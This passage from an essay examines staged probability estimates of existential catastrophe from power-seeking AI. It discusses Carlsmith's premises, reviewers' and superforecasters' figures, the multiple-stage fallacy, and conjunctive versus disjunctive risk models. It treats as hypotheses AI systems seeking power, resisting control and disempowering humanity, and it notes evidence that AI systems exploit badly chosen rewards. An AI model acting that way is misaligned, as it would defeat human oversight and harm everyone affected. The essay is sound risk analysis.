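Carlsmith asks readers to hold his numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is again about 5%, but he deliberately made the two versions consistent, so the match does little to confirm the estimate.

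The product is also a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, since such a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith says he would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

### Later revisions

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying his estimate had risen to more than 10%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he wrote that the technology AI companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. That statement has no deadline and isn't limited to the six premises, so it may not be directly comparable with the earlier figures. He didn't publish new numbers for the premises with either statement, so outsiders can't tell which premises he had changed his mind about.

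The spread of AI agents since 2021 has made the feasibility and incentives premises look much safer. Purely as an illustration, setting both to 100% and leaving the others alone gives

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099

or about 10%. This happens to be close to Carlsmith's revised figure, but it isn't how he reached it, and it probably isn't a good estimate either. His 40% for alignment difficulty allowed for the fact that researchers might have 50 years to make progress. If the systems arrive decades earlier than that, researchers will have had less time, and the 40% should arguably go up. Evidence about one premise can therefore change the right figure for the next, and anyone who updates a staged estimate has to go back through the whole chain.

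### Where the reviewers disagreed

Twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own probabilities, and the table shows seven of these alongside his. The three reviewers in the table not yet introduced are Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, and Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasters who specialize in AI.

| | Feasibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Serious harm | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
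|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
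| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | – | – | – | above 77% |

Soares skipped the incentives premise and assigned a single probability of 95% to everything after alignment difficulty. The product is 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 77%.

His overall figure is more than three million times Thorstad's. Carlsmith's product is about 233,000 times Thorstad's, and most of that gap comes from two premises. Carlsmith's figure for alignment difficulty is 400 times Thorstad's and his figure for disempowerment is 80 times Thorstad's, which together make a factor of 32,000. The incentives premise adds a factor of 4 and serious harm a factor of about 2. Thorstad is slightly more confident than Carlsmith about feasibility and catastrophe.

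Thorstad is an outlier, but less extreme reviewers also disagree most about the same two premises. Kokotajlo's figure for alignment difficulty is 5 times Garfinkel's, and his figure for disempowerment is about 3 times as high. Feasibility comes next, at about 2.6 times. Garfinkel thought it might be easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power. Kokotajlo expected few useful warnings and a poor response to them.

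Faster progress in AI does little to settle this argument. If Thorstad became certain of both feasibility and incentives and kept his other estimates the same, his overall estimate would rise to about 0.00015%, or roughly one in 700,000. His original figure, about one in 5 million, is below Borel's cutoff of one in a million for probabilities that people can ignore. So the objection that the risk is too small to act on can still apply to an argument with a detailed mechanism and six explicit premises, depending on whose estimates are used for the premises.

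Kokotajlo's premises multiply to about 44%, but his overall figure is 65%. The reviewers didn't have to calculate the overall figure from the premises, and the premises don't cover every catastrophe. Lifland, for instance, gave 30% for Carlsmith's argument but 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI. Kokotajlo and Soares also worried that splitting a risk into many stages makes it look too small, and Lifland made a related complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

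These reviews aren't independent measurements of the risk. Four of the twelve reviewers gave the incentives premise exactly Carlsmith's 80%, and one of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, also repeated Carlsmith's figures for alignment difficulty and serious harm. The reviewers may have agreed with Carlsmith, or they may have started from his numbers and adjusted only where they had a definite objection. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah avoided this anchoring by filling in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's. He reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3% and later thought 4% would be closer. But his estimate still relied on Carlsmith's way of dividing up the risk.

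### The superforecasters' answers

Carlsmith pointed out that most of the people he discussed AI risk with were unusually worried about it. Open Philanthropy funded a review of the same premises by superforecasters, who were chosen for their strong record of accurate predictions. The forecasting company Good Judgment recruited them under a $231,000 contract. They first worked alone, then discussed the questions on a shared platform where others joined them, and made their final updates in May 2023.

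Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). The median answers were 80% for feasibility, 90% for incentives, 58% for alignment difficulty, 25% for serious harm, 5% for disempowerment and 40% for catastrophe. Multiplied together, these come to

0.80 × 0.90 × 0.58 × 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.40 ≈ 0.002

or about 0.2%. But when the superforecasters estimated the probability that all six premises were true, their median answer was 1%, five times as high.

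Both figures can be correct, because the product of the medians (the middle answers) generally differs from the median of the products. For example, three forecasters might judge two premises. Ann gives them 10% and 80%, Bob gives them 80% and 10%, and Cal gives both 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, so the medians multiply to 1%. But the forecasters' own products are 8%, 8% and 1%, so the median of their products is 8%. All three multiplied correctly, but multiplying the medians combines two 10% estimates that only Cal holds together.

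The superforecasters may also have judged the overall risk directly instead of multiplying. The survey asked them whether the two methods gave different answers, because a long chain might bias the product downwards. The published medians don't show how much of the gap each explanation accounts for. The 1% is the better measure of what the group believed about the whole argument, while the premise medians better show where its doubts lay.

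Those doubts were mostly about the end of the chain. The superforecasters' medians imply about a 10% chance of trillion-dollar damage from power-seeking AI, not far below Carlsmith's 13.5%. But they gave such damage only a 5% chance of growing into permanent disempowerment, compared with his 40%. They also put the chance that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe at 40%, compared with his 95%. Carlsmith regards that last question as largely one of ethics, where a good forecasting record is less relevant, and this seems right. Using his 95% would raise their product only to 0.5%, however, so the disagreement about whether damage would lead to disempowerment matters more.

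Some of their other answers are hard to reconcile. They gave only a 40% chance by 2070 to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans at most kinds of thinking, but an 80% chance to the systems in Carlsmith's feasibility premise. Both answers could be right because the definitions differ, though Carlsmith doubted that the difference justified so large a gap. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2070, they also put the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6%. Multiplying that by 40% gives 2.4%, several times the product of the six medians, though over a much longer period.

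Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat. He said that the superforecasters' written arguments hadn't moved him much, that superforecasters were less proven on questions about the distant future, and that he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was.

### Counting the ways to survive

It is also possible to start from the ways in which humanity might avoid disaster. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog did this when reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone. He lists five things that could prevent this, and gives each one a probability on the assumption that the ones before it have failed:

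- People never build superintelligent agents (10%).
- Ordinary training produces systems that are safe enough (70%).
- Researchers find better methods of alignment in time (70%).
- A frightening near miss leads people to shut the technology down (60%).
- The AI turns out to be unable to kill or disempower everyone (20%).

Catastrophe requires all five to fail:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

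The result is 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog calls himself a rosy optimist by the standards of people who study the subject, but he still thinks the situation is dire. The figure covers only misaligned AI, and he gives perhaps another 8% to people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment.

Bentham's Bulldog is optimistic about ordinary training because it rewards friendly behavior directly in many situations, and because existing models mostly behave well. He is hopeful about a shutdown partly because, after Chernobyl, countries closed nuclear plants whose risks he considers very low. Yudkowsky and Soares give almost no chance to ordinary training being enough. If he agreed with them on that and kept his other figures, his estimate would rise to 8.6%. If he also gave up hope of better methods, it would be about 29%. That is still far from their near-certainty, because he would still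 expect people to shut the technology down more often than not.

Bentham's Bulldog's total is fairly close to Carlsmith's 5%, but they reach it differently. They roughly agree on the later steps, though these don't match exactly. Bentham's Bulldog gives a 32% chance of disaster once alignment has failed, and Carlsmith gives about 25% once he has assumed that alignment is hard. They differ more on the earlier step, where Bentham's Bulldog gives only a 9% chance that both of his hopes for alignment fail, while Carlsmith gives 40% to his premise that alignment is hard. Carlsmith's lower 2021 figures for feasibility and incentives then bring the totals closer together, so the two report similar probabilities despite disagreeing about alignment in ways that matter for deciding what to do.

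*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) also organizes the question around the ways humanity could survive. In some stories AI never becomes extremely powerful. In others it does, but its goals prevent it from destroying humanity, or people can reliably detect and disable systems that would. If there were four such stories and each had a 50% chance of failing given that the earlier ones had failed, the risk of destruction would be about 6%. With a 90% chance of failing for each, it would be about 66%.

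If a list of survival stories omits a way humanity could survive, such as several powerful AI systems keeping one another in check, the product will overstate the risk. Carlsmith's list leaves out some routes to disaster, so it understates the risk.

One way to include more routes is to add them up. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the formula

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability of transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the economy on a very large scale, and p₂ is the probability that such AI takes over. p₃ is the probability that the AI has bad aims, and p₄ is the probability that people are unable to correct it. Either fault is enough for disaster, so if p₃ and p₄ are both 50%, 75% of takeovers end in disaster. A chain that required both faults would give only 25%.

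*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects more generally that using one multiplication for every kind of AI risk hides important differences between mechanisms. It separates existential outcomes that follow a specified large-scale catastrophe from those that don't, such as a gradual, permanent loss of control. Carlsmith's harm premise requires a trillion dollars of damage, so a slow, outwardly peaceful loss of control could fall outside his estimate.

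### What the stages provide

Pascal, in effect, also made a staged estimate. He put the chance that the mugger had the powers at one in a quadrillion, and the chance that the mugger both had them and was honest at one in 10 quadrillion. By the chain rule, he gave a mugger with real powers a one in ten chance of being honest. Dividing the claim into two steps didn't protect him, because he couldn't investigate either one.

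People can investigate some of Carlsmith's premises, and they can reject one while accepting the rest. For example, Bentham's Bulldog put the chance that a superintelligent AI could kill or disempower everyone at 70%, partly because he thought advanced models could run only in data centers. When he learned that they might soon run on a personal computer, he raised it to 80%, which increased his overall estimate from 2.3% to 2.6%. Pascal's mugger never says anything specific enough for any fact to change the odds.

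The effect of stronger evidence is just as easy to follow. Suppose a test either multiplies or divides the odds by 4, as before, and everyone agrees that it bears only on alignment difficulty. A positive result would raise Carlsmith's figure for that premise from 40% to 73% and his total from 5.1% to 9.3%. A negative result would lower them to 14% and 1.8%. Thorstad would have to revise his total in the same direction, but a positive result would still leave it just under one in a million.

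That example also shows that the stages don't provide evidence for the numbers people start with. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes, there is no standard method for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe, so splitting the question replaces one judgment with several. Someone who knew nothing about AI and answered 50% to each of Bentham's Bulldog's five questions would get 3.1%, close to his considered 2.6%. A reader has to look at the reasons behind each figure, because the total can look equally precise with or without them.

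Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, examined the support for premises much like Carlsmith's. She found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly chosen rewards, but little evidence of goal misgeneralization and no public example of misaligned power-seeking. She called the overall evidence "concerning but inconclusive". She also interviewed six AI researchers who worked on existential risk, and several told her that experiments were only a small part of why they were worried. One guessed that theoretical arguments deserved 60% of the weight and experiments 40%, but admitted more or less making the figures up.

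The evidence on misbehavior is much better now, but it still isn't enough to derive a probability for the alignment or harm premises. There is even less evidence for disempowerment, the other premise people disagree about most. Nobody has seen how governments would respond to a trillion dollars of damage from AI systems that were resisting control, so Carlsmith's 40% and the superforecasters' 5% both rest on analogies with other disasters and on general views about how well institutions work. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that these probabilities are subjective therefore applies to some premises much more than to others.

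People can know where they disagree and still not come to agree. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together forecasters who were worried about AI and forecasters who weren't, and looked for questions that might settle the dispute. According to *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, neither group moved much towards the other. Their forecasts of existential catastrophe were about 20 percentage points apart, and the answer to one of the best short-term questions they found was expected to narrow that gap by only about one point.

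## Whether long chains make the answer too low

Some of the people most worried about AI distrust staged estimates more than the skeptics do. Yudkowsky named the "multiple-stage fallacy", the alleged error of making an outcome look improbable by listing many steps and giving each a moderate probability. If he is right, spelling out a mechanism puts defenders of AI risk arguments at a disadvantage, because each step they add to make the story easier to check also lowers the estimate.

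### Six stages to a nomination

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver, known for his election forecasts, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online reference work, uses his reasoning as its main example. Silver listed six stages: an early free-for-all, a period of heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance of getting through each one:

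0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016

Trump's nomination alone doesn't show that 2% was the wrong answer in August, since unlikely things sometimes happen. The better evidence comes from late March 2016, when Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures for the last two implied a 25% chance from there, while prediction markets, where people bet on events at prices that work as probabilities, gave Trump 75%. Silver's figures for the late stages should have assumed that Trump had already passed the first four, but Silver apparently hadn't pictured how strong a candidate Trump would be in that case.

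Using the markets' 75% for the last two stages together raises the total only to 4.7%. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes Silver's review of his mistake, where he wrote that 2% or 5% was too low but 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. A total of 12% would have required about 63% for each of the first four stages, rather than 50%. An error of 13 percentage points is hard to notice in a single guess, but four such errors in the same direction reduce the total from 12% to 4.7%.

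Silver did adjust as the campaign went on. According to Morris (2016), he gave Trump 12% or 13% in early January. Iowa hadn't voted yet, so Trump had passed at most two stages, which would have given him a chance of about 6% at most under the August figures.

The stages may not have been the main problem, though. Silver admitted that he had "acted like a pundit" instead of building a statistical model. In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, the election forecaster Sam Wang (2016) agreed and added that the data had long pointed toward Trump. Someone who ignored the polls could have reached 2% without splitting the question into stages.

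### How a chain goes wrong

Arbital's entry describes three errors: conditioning too weakly on the earlier steps, missing alternative routes, and giving every step a middling probability.

Weak conditioning is the hardest to avoid, because people can commit it while knowing the rule. Suppose someone is torn equally between two views of AI. On the pessimistic view, each of three steps toward disaster has an 80% chance of happening. On the optimistic view, each has a 20% chance. Every step then looks like a 50% chance, and multiplying gives 12.5%. But if the first step happens, the pessimistic view becomes four times as credible as the optimistic one, so the second step's probability rises to 68%. If that happens too, the third step's probability rises to 76%:

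0.50 × 0.68 × 0.76 ≈ 0.26

The correct answer is more than twice the careless one. People will probably make this adjustment without effort if they see the first two steps happen, but they tend to adjust too little if they only imagine those steps while still feeling that they won't happen.

A list of steps can leave out routes to the outcome. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a fight at the convention, so Silver had multiplied in the probability of a step that Trump didn't need. Better estimates of each step's probability don't correct this error. The forecaster has to add the probability of reaching the outcome without that step.

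People are reluctant to say 95% or 99%, so they give middling probabilities to steps that deserve higher ones, and the product comes out too low. Ten steps at 70% each multiply to less than 3%, whatever the steps are about. In March 2016, the markets' 75% corresponded to roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. Those numbers would have sounded rash to anyone who had read that people's 90% predictions often come true less than 90% of the time, so learning about overconfidence can make this error worse. A skeptic who wants a low total can also keep adding steps. Yudkowsky called staged estimation "a doomed methodology" and recommended that nobody use it.

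The claim that long chains make the answer too low goes too far. A forum commenter once defended it using the same kind of calculation he or she was criticizing, multiplying the chances of not underestimating each of six steps (90%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 55% and 50%) to get an 8% chance of a sound estimate.

### Kaufman's defense

Yudkowsky's other example was a calculation by the blogger Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, the freezing of bodies after death in the hope of reviving them later. Yudkowsky called the calculation "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman replies that he had explained in a footnote that each probability was conditional on the earlier steps going well. For instance, his probability that the cryonics company would go out of business applied only if society hadn't collapsed. He also thought it unlikely that simulating his brain would be too expensive,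 since a society that had got that far would almost certainly have cheap computers.

Kaufman considered another route, in which doctors revive his body directly, but gave it less than 0.1% because the preserving chemicals are so toxic. He concedes more about middling probabilities. His first version had so many categories of "other" problems that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure. He corrected this in a second version, which Yudkowsky still regarded as a trick. But Kaufman wanted cryonics to work, and he had set the probability at which he would sign up before doing the calculation, so he wasn't looking for a low number.

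He also grants that it is very hard to imagine several surprising events and absorb them as fully as if they had happened. He treats this as a reason to trust such predictions less, but not to stop making them. This seems right, though it leaves open how much less to trust them.

Kaufman points out that two alleged failures are too few to condemn a method. There may be only one, since nobody yet knows whether cryonics works. His example of success is the conversion funnel, which businesses use to predict how many people will buy something. They estimate the share of people who get through each step toward a purchase, then multiply the shares. Kaufman reports that this works much better than guessing the final share directly. But a business can count how many customers get through each step and correct its figures, which nobody can do for the disempowerment of humanity. Although funnels are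 good evidence for multiplying estimates, they are therefore poor evidence that the estimates are accurate for events that have never happened.

### What Carlsmith's reviewers have in common

The probabilities that Carlsmith's reviewers gave can be used for a rough check of whether people's answers to different premises move together. A forum writer who thinks long chains usually give answers that are too low compared the reviewers' figures for every pair of the six premises. Of the 15 correlations, 13 were positive, meaning that reviewers who gave a high probability to one premise tended to give a high probability to the other. If each correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the rest, the chance of at least 13 positive ones would be about 0.4%.

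The same writer warned readers to trust this "almost not at all". The correlations aren't independent, because each premise appears in five of them. The calculation also left out one reviewer and divided Soares's single figure for several premises into equal parts, and that equal division would tend to make the answers look alike. The writer also wondered whether the result would have gone into the post if it had been the opposite.

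Even a solid correlation between reviewers wouldn't show that any of them had multiplied badly. Kokotajlo could give high figures to both alignment difficulty and disempowerment because he holds one general view that supports both, and still condition correctly. The pattern does suggest that such general views exist. If a reader who rejects the pessimistic view is asked to assume that alignment turned out to be hard, they have to assume that the pessimists were right about something important, and should take the pessimists' view of the next premise more seriously.

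This is difficult because the reader doesn't find out why the pessimists were right. The forum writer compares the reader to a trader who bets against the market on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, on a different company each day, and loses money every time. On Thursday the trader has no better theory about the next company, but should still hesitate to bet against the market again.

### Harms against Bentham's Bulldog

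In February 2026 Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accused Bentham's Bulldog of all three errors. In his post, *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, he criticizes the 2.6% estimate, which came from multiplying the chances that each of five possible safeguards would fail.

Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the charge, writing that he was explicitly conditioning on the failure of the earlier safeguards. He also argued that his case differed from Silver's. Anyone who learned that Trump had passed three stages should have expected him to pass the rest, but learning that an AI is misaligned and that no frightening near miss occurred still doesn't make it certain that everyone will die. He added that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply all the probabilities an argument needs, and Tversky and Kahneman's experiments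 support him on that.

Harms answers that calling an estimate conditional doesn't make it so, and his best evidence is that Bentham's Bulldog double counts. Bentham's Bulldog gives ordinary training a 70% chance of producing safe systems. He then supposes that it has failed, and gives better methods a 70% chance of succeeding. But his reasons for hope in those methods include directing an AI's drives through reinforcement learning and training it in many environments, which are largely what he has just supposed failed. Harms suggests merging the two safeguards into one with a 91% chance of success, which is arithmetically the same but looks like a much bolder claim.

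A commenter objected that Harms had read the first safeguard too narrowly, as one technique based on human ratings, when Bentham's Bulldog meant current methods in general. Harms accepted that much of his argument about training might fail as a result. His double counting objection still holds, though, because the more methods the first safeguard covers, the fewer remain for the second. That objection applies less to some of Bentham's Bulldog's other reasons, such as lie detectors for AI and help from AI systems with alignment research.

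Harms also disputes the 60% chance that a near miss would lead people to shut the technology down. An AI would have to do something frightening, and people would have to notice, unite to stop it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. Harms cites Bentham's Bulldog's own remark that five steps at 80% each come to about one in three. The objection is fair, but it also relies on a long chain with a middling figure at every step. People frightened enough to unite against an AI and defeat it would probably be more willing than usual to ban the technology.

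Harms lists four routes that the chain leaves out: deliberate misuse, a single power-hungry system among many safe ones, a gradual loss of human influence, and dangers nobody has thought of. The last three are real gaps, but Bentham's Bulldog had counted misuse separately, so its omission matters only to someone who takes 2.6% as the total risk from AI.

It is possible to estimate how much these criticisms matter. Suppose the failure of ordinary training lowers the chance that better methods work from 70% to 40%, and the chance of a shutdown falls from 60% to 33%:

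0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.67 × 0.8 ≈ 0.087

The correction more than triples the estimate, to almost 9%, but that is still far below the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares.

Harms would replace the five stages with two: humanity might not build superintelligence, and if it does, things might turn out fine. In those terms, Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 97% chance that things turn out fine if humanity builds it. Harms thinks anyone who gives less than a 5% chance of catastrophe in that case is overconfident or uninformed. Using two stages makes such confidence easier to see. But Carlsmith has warned that leaving a claim undivided can hide how many separate things it requires, and "things might turn out fine" requires many.

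### Chains that make the risk look too high

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps lowers the probability of whatever outcome the chain ends in. If that outcome is survival, the same errors make the estimate of the danger too high.

Harms mocks the habit of choosing a cautious-sounding figure for every step, using the example of humanity surviving a century with superintelligence, which requires surviving each year in turn. Someone who knows nothing about a distant year like 2093 might think 99% is a reasonable chance of surviving it. Using 99% for every year gives 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about a 37% chance of surviving the century and a 63% chance of doom. A 90% chance of surviving the century would require about 99.9% a year. Keeping the figure at 99% also leaves out what people would have learned by 2093, since decades of living safely alongside superintelligence would be good evidence that the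 arrangement was stable.

An online dialogue between an invented pessimist and an invented optimist applies the point to AI safety. The pessimist says that perhaps two dozen things will change when AI systems become too powerful to correct, and that people can't be expected to get all of them right on the first attempt. The optimist replies that this looks like a multiple-stage fallacy. With 24 requirements at 95% each, the chance of meeting them all is

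0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.29

For an overall chance of 90%, each requirement would need a chance of about 99.6%, which almost nobody would give if asked about them one at a time. The optimist concludes that the requirements probably aren't independent. A training method that works well in 23 unfamiliar situations may have captured something general that also works in the next.

The optimist draws a comparison with image generators. Someone could once have argued that they would never work because they had to get hands, birds, color and composition all right. They work anyway, because a system that learns to draw one thing well has learned much of what it needs for the others. A commenter pointed out a weakness in this comparison. Developers got image generators to work through years of harmless bad pictures, while the pessimist is worried about a case where the first serious failure may be the last. So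 the reply refutes the 29% figure, but it doesn't show that the requirements are easy to meet without practice.

### Which outcome needs everything to go right

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a forum reference entry, names the two structures. In a conjunctive model, a disaster happens only if all of several conditions hold. In a disjunctive model, any one condition is enough, so the disaster is at least as probable as the most probable condition. With three independent conditions at 20% each, the probability of disaster is 0.8% in the conjunctive model and 49% in the disjunctive model. Real disasters often mix the two structures, as when one could happen if A and B both hold or if C alone holds.

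Carlsmith models catastrophe as requiring all six of his premises to hold. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, argues instead that humanity's survival requires several things to go right. Humanity must find a strategy for using artificial general intelligence that prevents global destruction, solve the technical problem of alignment, and have organizations that function well enough internally to handle the technology safely. He argues that failure at any of these is enough for ruin, and puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, not counting misuse.

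Lifland makes the related complaint that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether a particular system would take over, and so to forget how many developers have to be kept from making the same mistake. He compares the problem to a strategy board game, where good players think about which positions would nearly guarantee a win. For AI, such a position would be one in which nobody will release a system that disempowers humanity. Lifland thinks this may justify very high probabilities that people are reluctant to give. Carlsmith replied that asking about good outcomes in general would bring in too much else, such as misuse and mediocre futures, but he agreed that a state where no one releases such systems is important.

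Logic alone doesn't determine which of the two structures is right. If catastrophe requires every safeguard to fail, then survival requires only one to work, and a commenter on Harms's post used this to argue that doom is the conjunctive outcome. That follows only if each safeguard is sufficient by itself. In the survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues, either alignment or oversight can save humanity without the other. For Soares, solving alignment achieves nothing if a careless organization doesn't use the solution. Assigning a 50% chance to each of the four survival stories puts the risk at about 6%, as before, but assigning 50% to each of Soares's three requirements puts it at 88%. Both figures depend only on the 50% assumption, the number of items, and whether survival requires one or all of them.

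Cappelen and colleagues started from survival partly because doing so shifts the burden of proof. People naturally call a story of destruction speculative, but they may find that their own account of how humanity survives is speculative too. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh considers this a better way to divide up the ways humanity could survive. The exercise is useful for skeptics, but shifting the burden of proof doesn't change any probabilities.

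Even when people agree on the structure, the total risk depends on how they divide the stories. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, starts from the same four stories at 50% each. Many oversight methods would use AI to watch AI, and Grossi argues that these work only if the watching AI is aligned, so they are unavailable if alignment has failed. Treating them as half of all oversight cuts its chance of success to 25% and raises the risk from 6.25% to 9.4%. Also excluding methods that depend on a successful ban raises the risk to 10.4%.

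Grossi then halves the original risk to 3.1% by adding a fifth story for "some other way of surviving", again at 50%. If that story were really four separate ones, the risk would fall to 0.39%. A person who knows nothing can therefore get anything from 0.39% to 10.4% by relabeling the possibilities. Grossi concludes that nobody can sensibly put a number on the unknown stories, and so probably not on the total either. This conclusion is a little strong, since evidence can favor some figures over others.

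Safeguards can also undermine one another. Grossi imagines a warning that leads governments to restrict AI and cut funding for research on it. If someone builds a powerful system anyway, the methods for controlling it may be out of date. The attempted ban would then have made oversight less likely to work, and a chain that lists only whether the ban succeeded would leave out that effect.

One way to avoid leaving out routes is to classify the outcomes. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) argues that every event that kills all or almost all humans belongs to at least one of five categories. That deals with missing routes to extinction, but not with futures where people survive and permanently lose control. The taxonomy also doesn't supply any probabilities. Since an event can belong to more than one category, adding up a separate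 probability for each may count some events twice. And someone reluctant to go below 2% for any category would reach a total of up to 10% just because the list has five entries.

### Testing a chain

Kaufman's habit of fixing a threshold before calculating is worth copying because it removes the temptation to add steps until the result looks right. Before multiplying, a forecaster can also describe the world in which the earlier steps have happened, including what people there would have learned and which experts they would now trust. In August, Silver might have asked himself what odds he would offer on Trump if Trump had just won four times. The forecaster should then drop any reason for hope or fear that depends on an earlier step having gone the other way.

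A forecaster can check middling probabilities by regrouping the steps. If the forecaster accepts 70% and 70% but not the 91% they imply, at least one of those figures is wrong. The check works best when the forecaster, or someone else, estimates the merged step without looking at the originals. The shorter version of Carlsmith's argument couldn't provide this check because he adjusted it to match the longer one.

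The most demanding test is to build one chain of steps to catastrophe and another to survival, and to include in each the routes that skip a step. The two total probabilities should add up to 100%. A forecaster who gets 6% for catastrophe and 12% for survival has left 82% unaccounted for, and has to decide which safeguards would be enough by themselves and which would work only together.

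## How uncertainty in each stage affects the product

Even a forecaster who lists the right stages and correctly conditions each one on those before it will be unsure of the probabilities. A stage assigned 40% might deserve 20% or 80%. Multiplying the probabilities compounds this uncertainty, and how much depends mostly on whether the errors tend to be in the same direction.

### How errors combine

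Suppose each of six estimates is wrong by a factor of 2 and is as likely to be too high as too low. If the errors are independent, some of them usually cancel. The product is exactly right when three estimates are too high and three are too low, which happens 31% of the time. It is off by a factor of 4 in 47% of cases, by a factor of 16 in 19%, and by a factor of 64 in only 3%.

To get a single typical error, statisticians work with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Independent errors of equal size then grow with the square root of their number, so the typical error in the product is a factor of

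2^√6 ≈ 5.5

If all six errors are in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 2⁶, or 64. Most real cases probably lie in between. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the product is typically off by a factor of about 24.

This arithmetic treats errors in both directions alike, but no probability can exceed 100%. Carlsmith's 95% for his last premise could be far too high but only slightly too low. His total of about 5% can be at most 20 times too low, while there is no limit to how many times too high it could be. (That doesn't make it more likely to be too high.)

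### A worked example

A forecaster might think the right probability for each of six stages is equally likely to be 90% or 30%, perhaps because two groups of experts disagree about every stage and the forecaster can't tell which group to believe. If the doubts are independent, they work like six coin flips. Each stage where the right figure is 90% instead of 30% triples the product.

| Stages at 90% | Product | Chance of this case |
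|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 9.4% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 23.4% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 31.3% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 23.4% |
| 5 | 17.7% | 9.4% |
| 6 | 53.1% | 1.6% |

The median product is about 2%, while the mean, which weights each product by its probability, is 4.7%. If the uncertainties are independent, the mean equals the product of the stage averages. Each of the six stages averages 60%, and 0.6⁶ is 4.7%.

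The mean is more than twice the median because the largest products pull it up. Cases with at least four stages at 90% have a combined probability of about a third but contribute 83% of the mean. So the forecaster can say, without contradiction, that the right product is probably 2% or less and that their credence in the outcome is 4.7%.

Now suppose one group of experts is right about everything. All six stages are at 90%, or all six are at 30%:

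(0.9⁶ + 0.3⁶) / 2 ≈ 0.27

The mean of the product is now about 27%, although each stage taken alone still averages 60%. A forecaster who multiplies six figures of 60%, instead of conditioning each stage on the earlier ones, gets 4.7%, which is too low by a factor of almost 6.

### Why expected value uses the mean

An insurer who set premiums by the median would lose money, even though the median is the more typical figure. Suppose the insurer sells 1,000 unrelated ventures a policy that pays out if the venture gets through six stages like those in the table. The median implies that about 20 will get through, but about 47 will, so the premiums would cover less than half of the claims.

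The same reasoning applies to an event that can happen only once. If someone is unsure which of several situations is real, their expected value calculation has to use the outcome's average probability across those situations, weighted by how likely each one is. In the table, that average is 4.7%.

Engineers who study nuclear accidents also multiply uncertain probabilities, and their rules follow this logic. For many risk results, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compares the mean of the uncertainty distribution with its limits. Its safety goals also use the mean (NRC, 1999). The agency requires analysts to allow for shared uncertainty when they use the same data to estimate the probability of two or more failures.

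For example, suppose two valves are of the same make, and tests leave it equally likely that valves of this make fail 1% or 9% of the time, an average of 5%. Multiplying 5% by 5% gives a 0.25% chance that both fail. But both valves have the same true failure rate, so the correct chance is the average of 1% squared and 9% squared, which is 0.41%. Deng (2018) observes that when analysts ignore this kind of link, multiplying mean inputs gives about the same mean as a full simulation.

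### A survey and a simulation

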